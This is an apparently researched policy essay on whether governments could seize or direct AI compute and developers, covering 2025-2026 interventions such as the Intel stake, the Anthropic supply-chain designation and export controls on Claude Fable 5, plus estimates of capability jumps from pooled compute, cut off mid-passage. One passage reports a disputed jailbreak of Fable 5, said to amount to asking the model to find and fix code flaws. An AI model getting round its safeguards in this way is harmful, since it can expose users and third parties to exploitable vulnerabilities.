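Much of an AI developer's value may lie in knowledge that officials cannot seize. jhallard argues that the leading companies have no reliable method for making a better model. Their researchers make risky decisions on incomplete evidence, and the ability to make them well belongs to particular people and teams. Meta hired star researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the leaders.

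These people can easily leave. Many are already rich, some joined for ideological reasons, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without its refusals. In this scenario, the work takes twice as long as usual because employees stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four important researchers resign within a month. Managers reorganize their teams, investors become nervous, and customers drift to competitors with better models, leaving the government in control of a company that has fallen behind.

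The usual reply is that a government can avoid this by keeping the existing managers under contract, as the Post Office did with AT&T in 1918. That would probably work for data centers, and it could help at an AI developer too, because employees would keep their colleagues and perhaps their shares. But in jhallard's scenario the managers are still in charge when the trouble starts. Employees react to what the government makes them do, so keeping the managers would protect the company only if most of the staff could accept the work.

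The contract approach may become more effective as AI automates research. jhallard compares a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The second company would look much more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to manage. Nobody knows when, or whether, the last essential researchers will become replaceable.

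This is a thought experiment by one former insider, and no government has yet taken over a leading AI developer. Meta's experience is imperfect evidence because Meta assembled a new team from people who had worked in different places, whereas a government that took a whole company would start with a team that already worked well together. I think the argument is most convincing where the staff oppose the purpose of the seizure, since many might work harder than before in a war they supported.

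### Three companies' sites, from day one to year three

Suppose the US government commandeers the AI data centers of three cloud companies, each with two million H100-equivalents. Two of the companies use Nvidia GPUs, and the third uses chips of its own design. The managers stay on under contract. The government now legally controls six million H100-equivalents, about 35 percent of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total. The shares below are assumptions, chosen to show the order in which control would become useful.

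**After a week**, the government can direct perhaps a quarter of the Nvidia chips, or one million H100-equivalents. These chips were idle, booked for short periods or running the companies' own experiments. Officials can use them for inference and many separate experiments. They do not yet know what most of the other chips are doing, and they cannot yet start a training run that needs a whole site.

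**After six months**, engineers have moved the data, and the third company's staff are running the project's work on their own chips. If officials leave a quarter of the total capacity for essential services, the project has 4.5 million H100-equivalents. It can train large models at individual sites, and across several where the links are fast enough. The first accelerators ordered since the seizure are arriving, as large purchases take about half a year by Epoch AI's estimate. If the government had bought nothing and world compute had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the seized machines' share of the world total would have fallen from 35 to 19 percent.

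After three years, the government's position depends mainly on the supply of new chips. The table shows what share of world compute the original six million H100-equivalents would make up if the government added no more and none wore out.

| World compute after the seizure | Seized machines' share after three years |
|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 1 percent |
| Doubles every year | 4 percent |
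| Nearly stops growing because Taiwan's fabs shut down (20 million H100-equivalents in total) | 30 percent |

The middle case may be more realistic than the first if chip manufacturing limits growth, as CNAS expects. To keep its original 35 percent in that case, the government would need 48 million H100-equivalents by the end of the third year, eight times what it seized. Data centers ordered on day one would be open by then, but a fab ordered the same day would still be a year or two from production.

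If the seizure took place in January 2027, TSMC's N3 fab and both packaging plants already under construction in Arizona should be working by January 2030. The United States could then make finished accelerators without Taiwan, provided it could get the memory. But private companies are building those plants, and they might stop if they thought the government would seize the plants too.

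## What governments have done to AI and chip companies since 2025

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have taken over the compute of a leading AI developer, but several have intervened in AI and chip companies in more limited ways. The US government has acquired stakes in about 40 companies, barred one AI developer from military work, and issued an order that took the same developer's best models offline for 18 days. The Dutch government gave itself a veto over a chipmaker's decisions, and Chinese officials have told companies which chips to buy.

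Officials have threatened and proposed much more than they have done. The table separates the three, starting with the least coercive.

| Measure | Kind | Legal basis | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| US subsidies for power plants and the grid | Act | DPA, Title III | Under way |
| US stake in Intel | Act | Chip subsidy law; challenged in court | Government is the largest shareholder |
| 5 percent of OpenAI for a public fund | Proposal | None yet | Under discussion in July 2026 |
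| Half the shares of large AI companies | Proposal | Senate bill | Not law |
| DPA order against Anthropic | Threat | DPA, Title I | Never issued |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Act | Two procurement laws | Upheld under one, ruled unconstitutional under the other |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Act | Export control law | Lifted after 18 days |
| Export controls on uncooperative developers | Threat | Export control law | Repeated in October 2026 |
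| Dutch control of decisions at Nexperia | Act | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | Suspended after seven weeks |

### Money for power plants and chipmakers

In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act (DPA). An executive order in March 2026 let Energy Secretary Chris Wright offer companies financial incentives to produce more energy. In April, President Trump formally determined that natural gas capacity and grid equipment, including transformers and transmission lines, were essential to national defense, which made them eligible for the money.

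Roll Call, a newspaper which covers Congress, listed the main projects in October. They included up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. Several were in places with close midterm races.

Data centers badly need this kind of equipment. The Virginia and West Virginia project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, nearly enough for three 100-megawatt sites if they got all of it. But the finding on gas cited military operations and the energy security of allies, and the government's announcements often stressed lower energy costs. Another $75 million went to a coal export terminal in California, which doesn't help American data centers. These grants may ease the power shortage a little, but they give officials no say over what any data center does.

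The government got more for its money at Intel, the only American company that makes leading-edge logic chips. In early August 2025 Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his ties to Chinese companies. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for about $8.9 billion. Much of that money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, with a 9.9 percent stake.

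The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control. Citing Intel's filings, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government has no board seat or special right to information and must vote with Intel's board on most matters. About a third of the shares were to stay in escrow until Intel met milestones under a Pentagon chip program. The deal also ended some of Intel's obligations by removing the government's right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the resulting profits.

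Officials have used informal influence instead. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel for their next big chip orders. Such calls could bring in customers, but officials would still need a priority order to decide who gets the wafers from Intel's Arizona fab.

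The portfolio has grown quickly. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counted 29 deals worth $26.5 billion by mid-2026. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026), a count kept at the Cato Institute, put the number of companies at 40 by October 23. Totals depend on what one includes. Roytburg points out that nine quantum computing deals the Commerce Department announced in a single week were closer to outline terms than finished contracts.

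Roytburg also finds that only one of the four agencies involved, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority from Congress to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for projects abroad. A lawsuit over the Intel stake argues that the government needs permission from Congress to become part owner of a public company.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned about 92 percent of the insurer AIG and 60 percent of General Motors, both far larger shares than it has in Intel. But it was rescuing those companies, and it sold its shares in both within about five years. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the new stakes are bids for control and that the government has no plan to sell them.

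The administration has also charged for permission to export. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. To refuse, the companies would have had to give up those sales.

### A public share of OpenAI

Unlike Intel, OpenAI itself raised the idea of government ownership. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a stake to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 the company published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund, and in July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares.

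A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join. Trump had confirmed the talks in June and told reporters that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

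The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) says nobody had decided who would run the fund, what votes the shares would carry or whether Congress would have to approve it. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation legally controls the company, so a new government shareholder might require changes to the foundation's rights.

Commentators disagree about Altman's motives. Altman says he wants the public to share in the gains from AI. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants investors to see the government as OpenAI's backer before the company sells shares to the public. Mallaby points to Intel, whose share price had risen by almost 400 percent since the government invested.

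Even if the deal goes through, it would transfer almost no compute, because OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware. A 5 percent shareholder could not order the company to run a government training job. However, OpenAI might find it harder to refuse a request from an administration whose goodwill supported its share price.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's longest conflict with an AI developer began over Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The military was already using Claude, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose.

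In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop the limits. If it refused, he would either compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA) or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential to national security.

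The government did not invoke the DPA. When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The availability of a substitute may explain why officials excluded Anthropic instead of forcing it to sell. A government would have a stronger motive for compulsion if one developer were far ahead.

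The Pentagon had based the designation on two procurement laws, so the case went to two courts. Challenges under one law go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the use of the other law in a trial court in California.

- **California, August 2026.** The court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- **Washington, September 25, 2026.** The appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

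Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals ruling and the California ruling against the government concern different statutes, so the government can keep enforcing the surviving designation.

Anthropic lost government business in the dispute, and some customers faced legal risk for using Claude, but the government did not take any of the company's chips or model weights. The appeals court's reasoning could matter in later cases. If a developer's ability to change its own model counts as a security risk, the Pentagon has an argument for demanding a copy of the weights to run on machines it controls.

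### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government used a more disruptive power against Anthropic on June 12, when it ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is.

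Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, American or foreign. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it did this rather than try to separate users by nationality. Sorting hundreds of millions of accounts in an evening would have been nearly impossible, so an order about foreigners in effect withdrew the models from Americans too. According to Tom's Hardware, these were the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware.

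The government and Anthropic give different accounts of why the government imposed the controls. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, later said that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, and that the controls followed within two hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models by this standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

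Whichever account is right, Anthropic complied before it objected. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks with the company ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. In late June it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, after Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. In July, Altman acknowledged that talks with the government had led to changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

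These cases are the closest the US government has come to controlling frontier AI. Officials decided who could use the best models and when, at a speed no DPA order against a developer has matched. But they did not take control of the hardware. Anthropic could reassign the chips that had been serving Fable 5 to its older models, and no government project gained any computing capacity.

### The task force and the threat of export controls

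On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence", and the White House announced an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance emphasized working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order led to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due in early 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the administration's AI czar, is expected to coordinate the group. Michael is a vice chair responsible for relations with the developers.

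When the task force started work, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael went further a few days later in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another tool. He also said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

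The task force's other leaders have sounded less confrontational. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes an administration divided between officials who favor some oversight, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and others, including Michael, who worry that rules would slow developers or reduce competition. Co-chair Scott Kupor opposes fixed rules because they could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials expect to rely heavily on outside audits and reports to company boards, since executives who mislead investors can face serious liability. The Commerce Department also runs officially voluntary reviews of new models, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken part.

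Michael is skeptical of new regulation but willing to threaten individual companies. These positions are consistent if the aim is to keep officials' discretion as wide as possible. Without a written rule to check against, a threatened company has to guess what Michael would count as cooperation. However, none of the October statements mentioned seizing chips or data centers, and Kupor summarized the president's instructions as staying ahead while finding a safe path.

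### Nexperia

The Dutch government intervened more in a chip company's management than the United States has. The company, Nexperia, is based in Nijmegen and makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, such as diodes and transistors. They cost little, but nearly every car contains hundreds. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before, against the chipmaker Nexperia. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Dutch and European supply. Nexperia could continue production, but for a year it could not move assets, technology or staff without permission. Karremans said he feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was transferring know-how and production out of Europe. A day earlier,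 the United States had extended its export restrictions on Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, to companies in which Wingtech held at least half the shares, so Nexperia was also under pressure to show its independence.

Some of Nexperia's European managers had also gone to court in Amsterdam. On October 7 the court suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it.

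Beijing responded within days of the minister's order, banning Nexperia's Chinese operations on October 4 from exporting many finished chips. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 percent of its chips in China, mainly at a plant in Dongguan. The Dutch government could not enforce its order there, and the plant's managers soon told employees to disregard instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. Headquarters then stopped sending wafers to the plant.

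Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it elsewhere in North America, while Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, on October 30, China began to exempt some shipments from the ban. Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The court's measures stayed in place, and the two halves of the company kept fighting over wafers and payments. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended.

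The order gave the Dutch government everything it legally could. It stopped any transfer of assets out of the Netherlands for seven weeks, without the government buying a share. But the Dutch government controlled only one end of the production process, and China's government controlled the other. American officials would have a similar problem if they seized TSMC's Arizona fabs before the United States had its own packaging plants. Taiwan's government is friendlier than China's, though seizing Taiwan's most important company would strain relations.

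Nexperia also differs from an AI chipmaker in how easily customers can replace its products and how quickly a shortage affects them. Carmakers could eventually find other suppliers of diodes, which is much harder with advanced accelerators. But few modern factories keep large stocks of cheap parts, so a small gap in supply stopped whole assembly lines, whereas a data center that misses a delivery of accelerators keeps running on the ones it has.

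### How China directs compute without seizing it

The Chinese government has stronger formal powers than the American one. A 2010 law on defense mobilization lets it requisition civilian property in an emergency, with compensation. Few companies would expect a court to block a requisition. The government has not publicly used such powers to take over AI compute. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance still own large data centers, but officials influence what goes into them and which companies get scarce chips.

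China has pushed companies to buy Chinese chips instead of foreign ones. In the summer of 2025, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export rules. In September, China's internet regulator told major technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Reuters reported in November that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips.

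The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that chip shortages in China were so severe that officials had begun to intervene in the distribution of output from SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and were giving Huawei priority. This is the closest Chinese equivalent to allocation under the American Defense Production Act. An American president would need that act, and probably a court victory, to do the same at Intel. Chinese officials may only need to instruct SMIC, because it has large state shareholders and depends on government support.

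The state also decides where much of the compute goes. Since 2022, a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing has steered data centers towards eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. A central investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, supports chipmaking. State bodies own small "golden shares" in a few companies, which give them unusual influence. One bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received a board seat.

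State direction has set back one of China's leading AI developers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs repeatedly failed, even with Huawei engineers on site, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. The failures delayed the model, though the experience may also have helped Huawei improve its products.

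This record suggests that a government can direct compute to some extent without seizing it. Chinese officials can influence a company's hardware choices because it depends on them for licenses, power and financing. But they have used that influence mainly to build up domestic chipmaking, and have left companies to compete in developing models. If Beijing wanted a single national project, it would still have to make those companies give up compute they are using to compete with their rivals.

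### The arguments over public ownership

The most ambitious plan for public ownership in the United States is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, filed in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares and have votes and board seats. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and estimated that it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Payments to about 340 million people would total $340 billion a year, or roughly 5 percent of the fund.

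The case for the plan is about the distribution of wealth and power. The richest 1 percent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the poorest half own 2.5 percent, according to Patterson and Mallaby. If AI replaces much human labor, more income will go to whoever owns the machines. Taxes on future profits could spread some of that income, but they would leave a small group of owners in charge of the technology, so Sanders wants votes as well as dividends. He made a related argument in 2022, when he opposed the CHIPS Act for giving profitable companies public money without asking for shares in return.

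Governments can own companies without having civil servants manage them. In *The Red and the Black*, a 2012 essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Seth Ackerman accepted that central planning had failed and that firms need profits and losses to guide them. He proposed that public funds own the capital while firms stay independent and compete in markets. Applied to AI, his model would have several publicly owned developers competing with one another, which is almost the opposite of a single state project.

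Sanders's $7 trillion fund must either include companies such as Google and Microsoft or assume enormous growth. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.2 trillion in their early 2026 funding rounds, so half of both would be $0.6 trillion. If the fund included such companies, the government would have half the votes at firms that own much of the world's AI compute. At the same rate of return as Sanders's fund, the 5 percent stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year.

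Libertarians object first to the discretion that ownership gives officials. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in May that presidents should not take equity stakes or trade export permission for revenue, because markets need general rules and not "personalized bargains". It also pointed to Trump's financial disclosures, which show that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had lifted the price. A president whose wealth rises with a company's share price has a private reason to help it, although nobody has alleged insider trading and the White House says that his children manage his assets through a trust.

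The second objection is that the next administration will inherit the tools. *Trump's Corporate Stakes Are a Gift to the Next Democratic President* (DeHaven, 2026) urges Republicans to end the experiment while they can. Some evidence supports this objection. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) found progressives already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals, and Daleep Singh, a former Biden adviser, has said that industrial policy is "here to stay".

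Another argument against government stakes is that they could slow innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, has long argued that the United States leads in digital technology because companies can try things without first asking permission. A developer whose largest shareholder is the government may feel that it has to ask. The GPT-5.6 delay suggests that a developer can feel this pressure even when the government owns no shares in it.

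Sanders's plan avoids part of Cato's criticism because it would apply one rule to all large AI companies through an act of Congress, whereas the Intel stake came from a private negotiation after the president had attacked the company's chief executive. The plan would not answer the deeper objection that governments misuse economic power. Supporters think a few unelected executives are more dangerous, and that voters can at least replace a government. Which side is right depends partly on whether the fund's managers could resist a president who wanted to use the fund's shareholder votes, and the bill's critics have good reason to doubt that they could. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, expects full nationalization of the leading AI companies whichever plan succeeds first.

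### The soft nationalization forecast

Two forecasts from 2024 differed on how the US government would gain control of advanced AI. Aschenbrenner expected a state project by 2027 or 2028. Under the soft nationalization forecast, control would build up gradually as the government's security worries grew. That forecast also listed particular tools, which can be compared with government actions since 2025.

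| Tool in the 2024 forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early government access to models | Commerce Department reviews, officially voluntary |
| Limits on release | GPT-5.6 delayed at the government's request |
| Limits on who may be a customer | Foreign nationals barred from two models for 18 days |
| Contracts for military AI | In use; Anthropic excluded |
| Government seats on developers' boards | None |
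| Compulsory reports on large training runs | Introduced under Biden, then rescinded |
| Merging developers into a federal agency | Not attempted |

The soft nationalization forecast has been more accurate so far, though the date Aschenbrenner predicted has not passed. The government has influenced what developers release and whom they serve without buying a developer, and it has moved between persuasion and compulsion, as predicted. But the forecast included so many possible tools that almost any intervention would seem to confirm it. It would have failed only if the government had left developers alone or merged them into one project.

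Some of its more specific expectations look weaker. It predicted growing control, but officials have also retreated several times, including by ending compulsory reporting and lifting the June export controls. It also assumed that officials would avoid hampering American research, yet the June order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the company's best models. Security explains only part of what happened. The OpenAI talks concerned money and public support, and a federal court found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was punishment for speech.

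The forecast has been least accurate about compute. It predicted that officials would track large clusters and perhaps require approval for big training runs, but companies must now tell the US government less about training than they had to in 2024. The government has mostly intervened when a company is ready to release a finished model. Intervening is easiest then, because an official can do it with a letter and needs no engineers or data centers. This kind of control would be of little use to a government that wanted to build its own model.

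## How large a capability jump pooled compute would bring

A government that pooled several developers' compute could train a larger model than any of them could train alone. The best available AI might then improve in one step, without the intermediate models that companies would otherwise have built. Researchers call this a capability jump. Its likely size matters both to a government in a race, which would want a jump, and to people worried about AI safety, who would fear one. The amount of pooled compute is fairly easy to estimate, but how much better the resulting model would be is much harder to estimate.

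### Epoch AI's estimate

In a July 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government consolidated private compute and spent on the scale of the Apollo program. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Such a run would be about 500 times larger than Grok 3's, the largest known at the time, and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

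They began with money. Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.8 percent, was worth about $244 billion a year in 2025. They assumed that the government would spend this much for three years, that 80 percent would go on hardware, and that chips would deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. An H100 delivered 2.2e10 operations per second per dollar. The run would last 100 days (8.64 million seconds), use 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, and gain a factor of two from less precise arithmetic:

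0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2e10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2e29 FLOP

As a check, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American buyers. The trend implied about $230 billion of hardware a year and 27 million H100-equivalents in the country by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on those chips would use about 3e29 FLOP. Using the speed and utilization from their spending calculation gives 1.9e29, which is closer to their headline figure.

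Berg and Ho estimated that powering that many chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to speed up construction. They concluded that the country would run short of chips before it ran short of electricity.

They expected a national project to bring compute growth forward by about two years. Consolidation alone would account for about one of those years, because it would multiply the compute of the largest project by four to five. Most of the second year must come from faster power construction and from putting a larger share of the country's chips into a single run, because Apollo-scale government spending of $244 billion a year was barely more than companies were already on course to spend on hardware.

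### How the estimate holds up in 2026

Private spending has since risen to about 2 percent of GDP, two and a half times Apollo's peak share, so a government would now have to spend far more than Berg and Ho assumed to make much difference.

Chips are also arriving ahead of schedule. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and roughly 72 percent of them, or 11.5 million, were probably in the United States. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. At that rate, the United States would have about 30 million by the end of 2026, passing Berg and Ho's figure of 27 million one year before the date they gave.

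Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million would need at least 18 gigawatts. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, but at the efficiency Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) expected of the average chip in 2027, the total would still be about 15 gigawatts, twice what Berg and Ho allowed. Gathering the chips at one site therefore looks much harder than they suggested, though a government could still use the chips where they are, since those sites already have power.

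The consolidation factor of four to five depends on whose compute the government takes. OpenAI, the largest user among the leading developers, had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025.

| What the government pools | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| The five leading developers' compute | 6.1 million | 3.5 |
| Enough to match Berg and Ho's estimate | 7.8 million | 4.5 |
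| All AI compute in the United States | 11.5 million | 6.6 |

To reach a 4.5-fold increase, the government would have to take about 1.7 million H100-equivalents from cloud customers and other users, on top of everything the five developers had.

The factor will probably shrink if the government waits. In a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean forecasts that the leading company's share of world compute will grow 1.5-fold a year, to about 20 percent by the end of 2027. If the United States still had 72 percent of world compute then, pooling every chip in the country would multiply the leader's compute by only 3.6. The forecast has done well so far. It put world compute at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, between Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million in operation and 20 million sold.

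### Converting extra compute into years

One way to judge a 4.5-fold increase is to ask how long a company would have taken to get there by ordinary growth:

years gained = log(increase in compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Consolidation would save exactly one year if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in compute for the largest training runs are close to that rate, ranging from four- to fivefold a year. Dean expected the leading company's total compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's supply growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. At that slower pace, consolidation would save more than a year.

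| Increase in compute | Years gained at 4.5-fold yearly growth | At 3.4-fold (Dean) | At 2.6-fold (Li's world figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4.5-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The slower rates may become more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because the company has to build data centers instead of renting chips, and eventually needs new fabs. Investors also prefer to pay for growth in stages and check the returns before investing more. A government that seized existing machines would skip both delays once, but would face them when it wanted more machines.

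The top row assumes that half of a pool 4.5 times the size of the leader's compute has to keep serving users. The project then has 2.25 times the leader's compute, and the gain falls to between 0.5 and 0.7 years at the first two growth rates. This estimate is cautious because it compares half of the pool with all of OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI was using about half of its compute for inference in 2025. If OpenAI and the state project each kept half for users, the project would still have 4.5 times as much compute for research as OpenAI. If the government cut off every user, the project would have nine times as much, for a gain of 1.5 to 1.8 years, but this would shut down services that a billion people use.

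New government spending would add less capability than pooling existing compute. If the government spent 0.8 percent of GDP on top of this year's private investment, compute purchases would rise by 40 percent. Even if the whole stock of compute rose by that much, the gain would be only about three months. The chip industry would also struggle to fill the orders.

### From compute to capability

Compute growth accounts for only part of a year's AI progress, because developers also find better algorithms that get more from each chip. Researchers measure the two together as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with a third of the chips, its effective compute has tripled.

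*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with 4.5-fold growth in training compute, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. A 4.5-fold increase in chips alone therefore equals a little over half a year of overall progress:

log(4.5) ÷ log(16) = 0.54 years

The same paper also measures how a model's time horizon changes with compute. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The paper compares models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds a roughly straight line when both compute and time horizon are plotted on logarithmic scales. Equal multiples of compute therefore bring equal multiples of time horizon, and each additional chip adds less than the one before.

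If ten times the compute triples the time horizon, a 4.5-fold increase would roughly double it, so a model that could handle four-hour tasks could then handle eight-hour ones. That would be a useful gain but not a qualitative change. The two model families are older and smaller than today's leading models, though, and some abilities might appear more suddenly than an average over many tasks suggests.

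Developers also need time to learn how to use more compute. Before a very large run, they usually train a series of smaller models to find out which settings work and what breaks as the model grows. Berg and Ho call these derisking runs, and suggest that they help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. Extra chips let developers run more trials at once, but they must still wait for one trial to finish when the design of the next depends on its result. Four one-month trials followed by a 100-day run take over seven months, even if every trial succeeds. A state project would also need months to get its newly acquired sites working together. If research stalled for half a year in the meantime, the project would lose about as much progress as it had gained from the extra chips.

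### When AI does the research

Pooled compute could bring a larger capability jump if it also sped up the search for better algorithms. Researchers need compute to test their ideas and to run the AI systems that now do part of the research.

The strongest evidence on how large a jump pooled compute would bring comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

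The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how compute and labor might combine. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the speed of discovery depends equally on two inputs:

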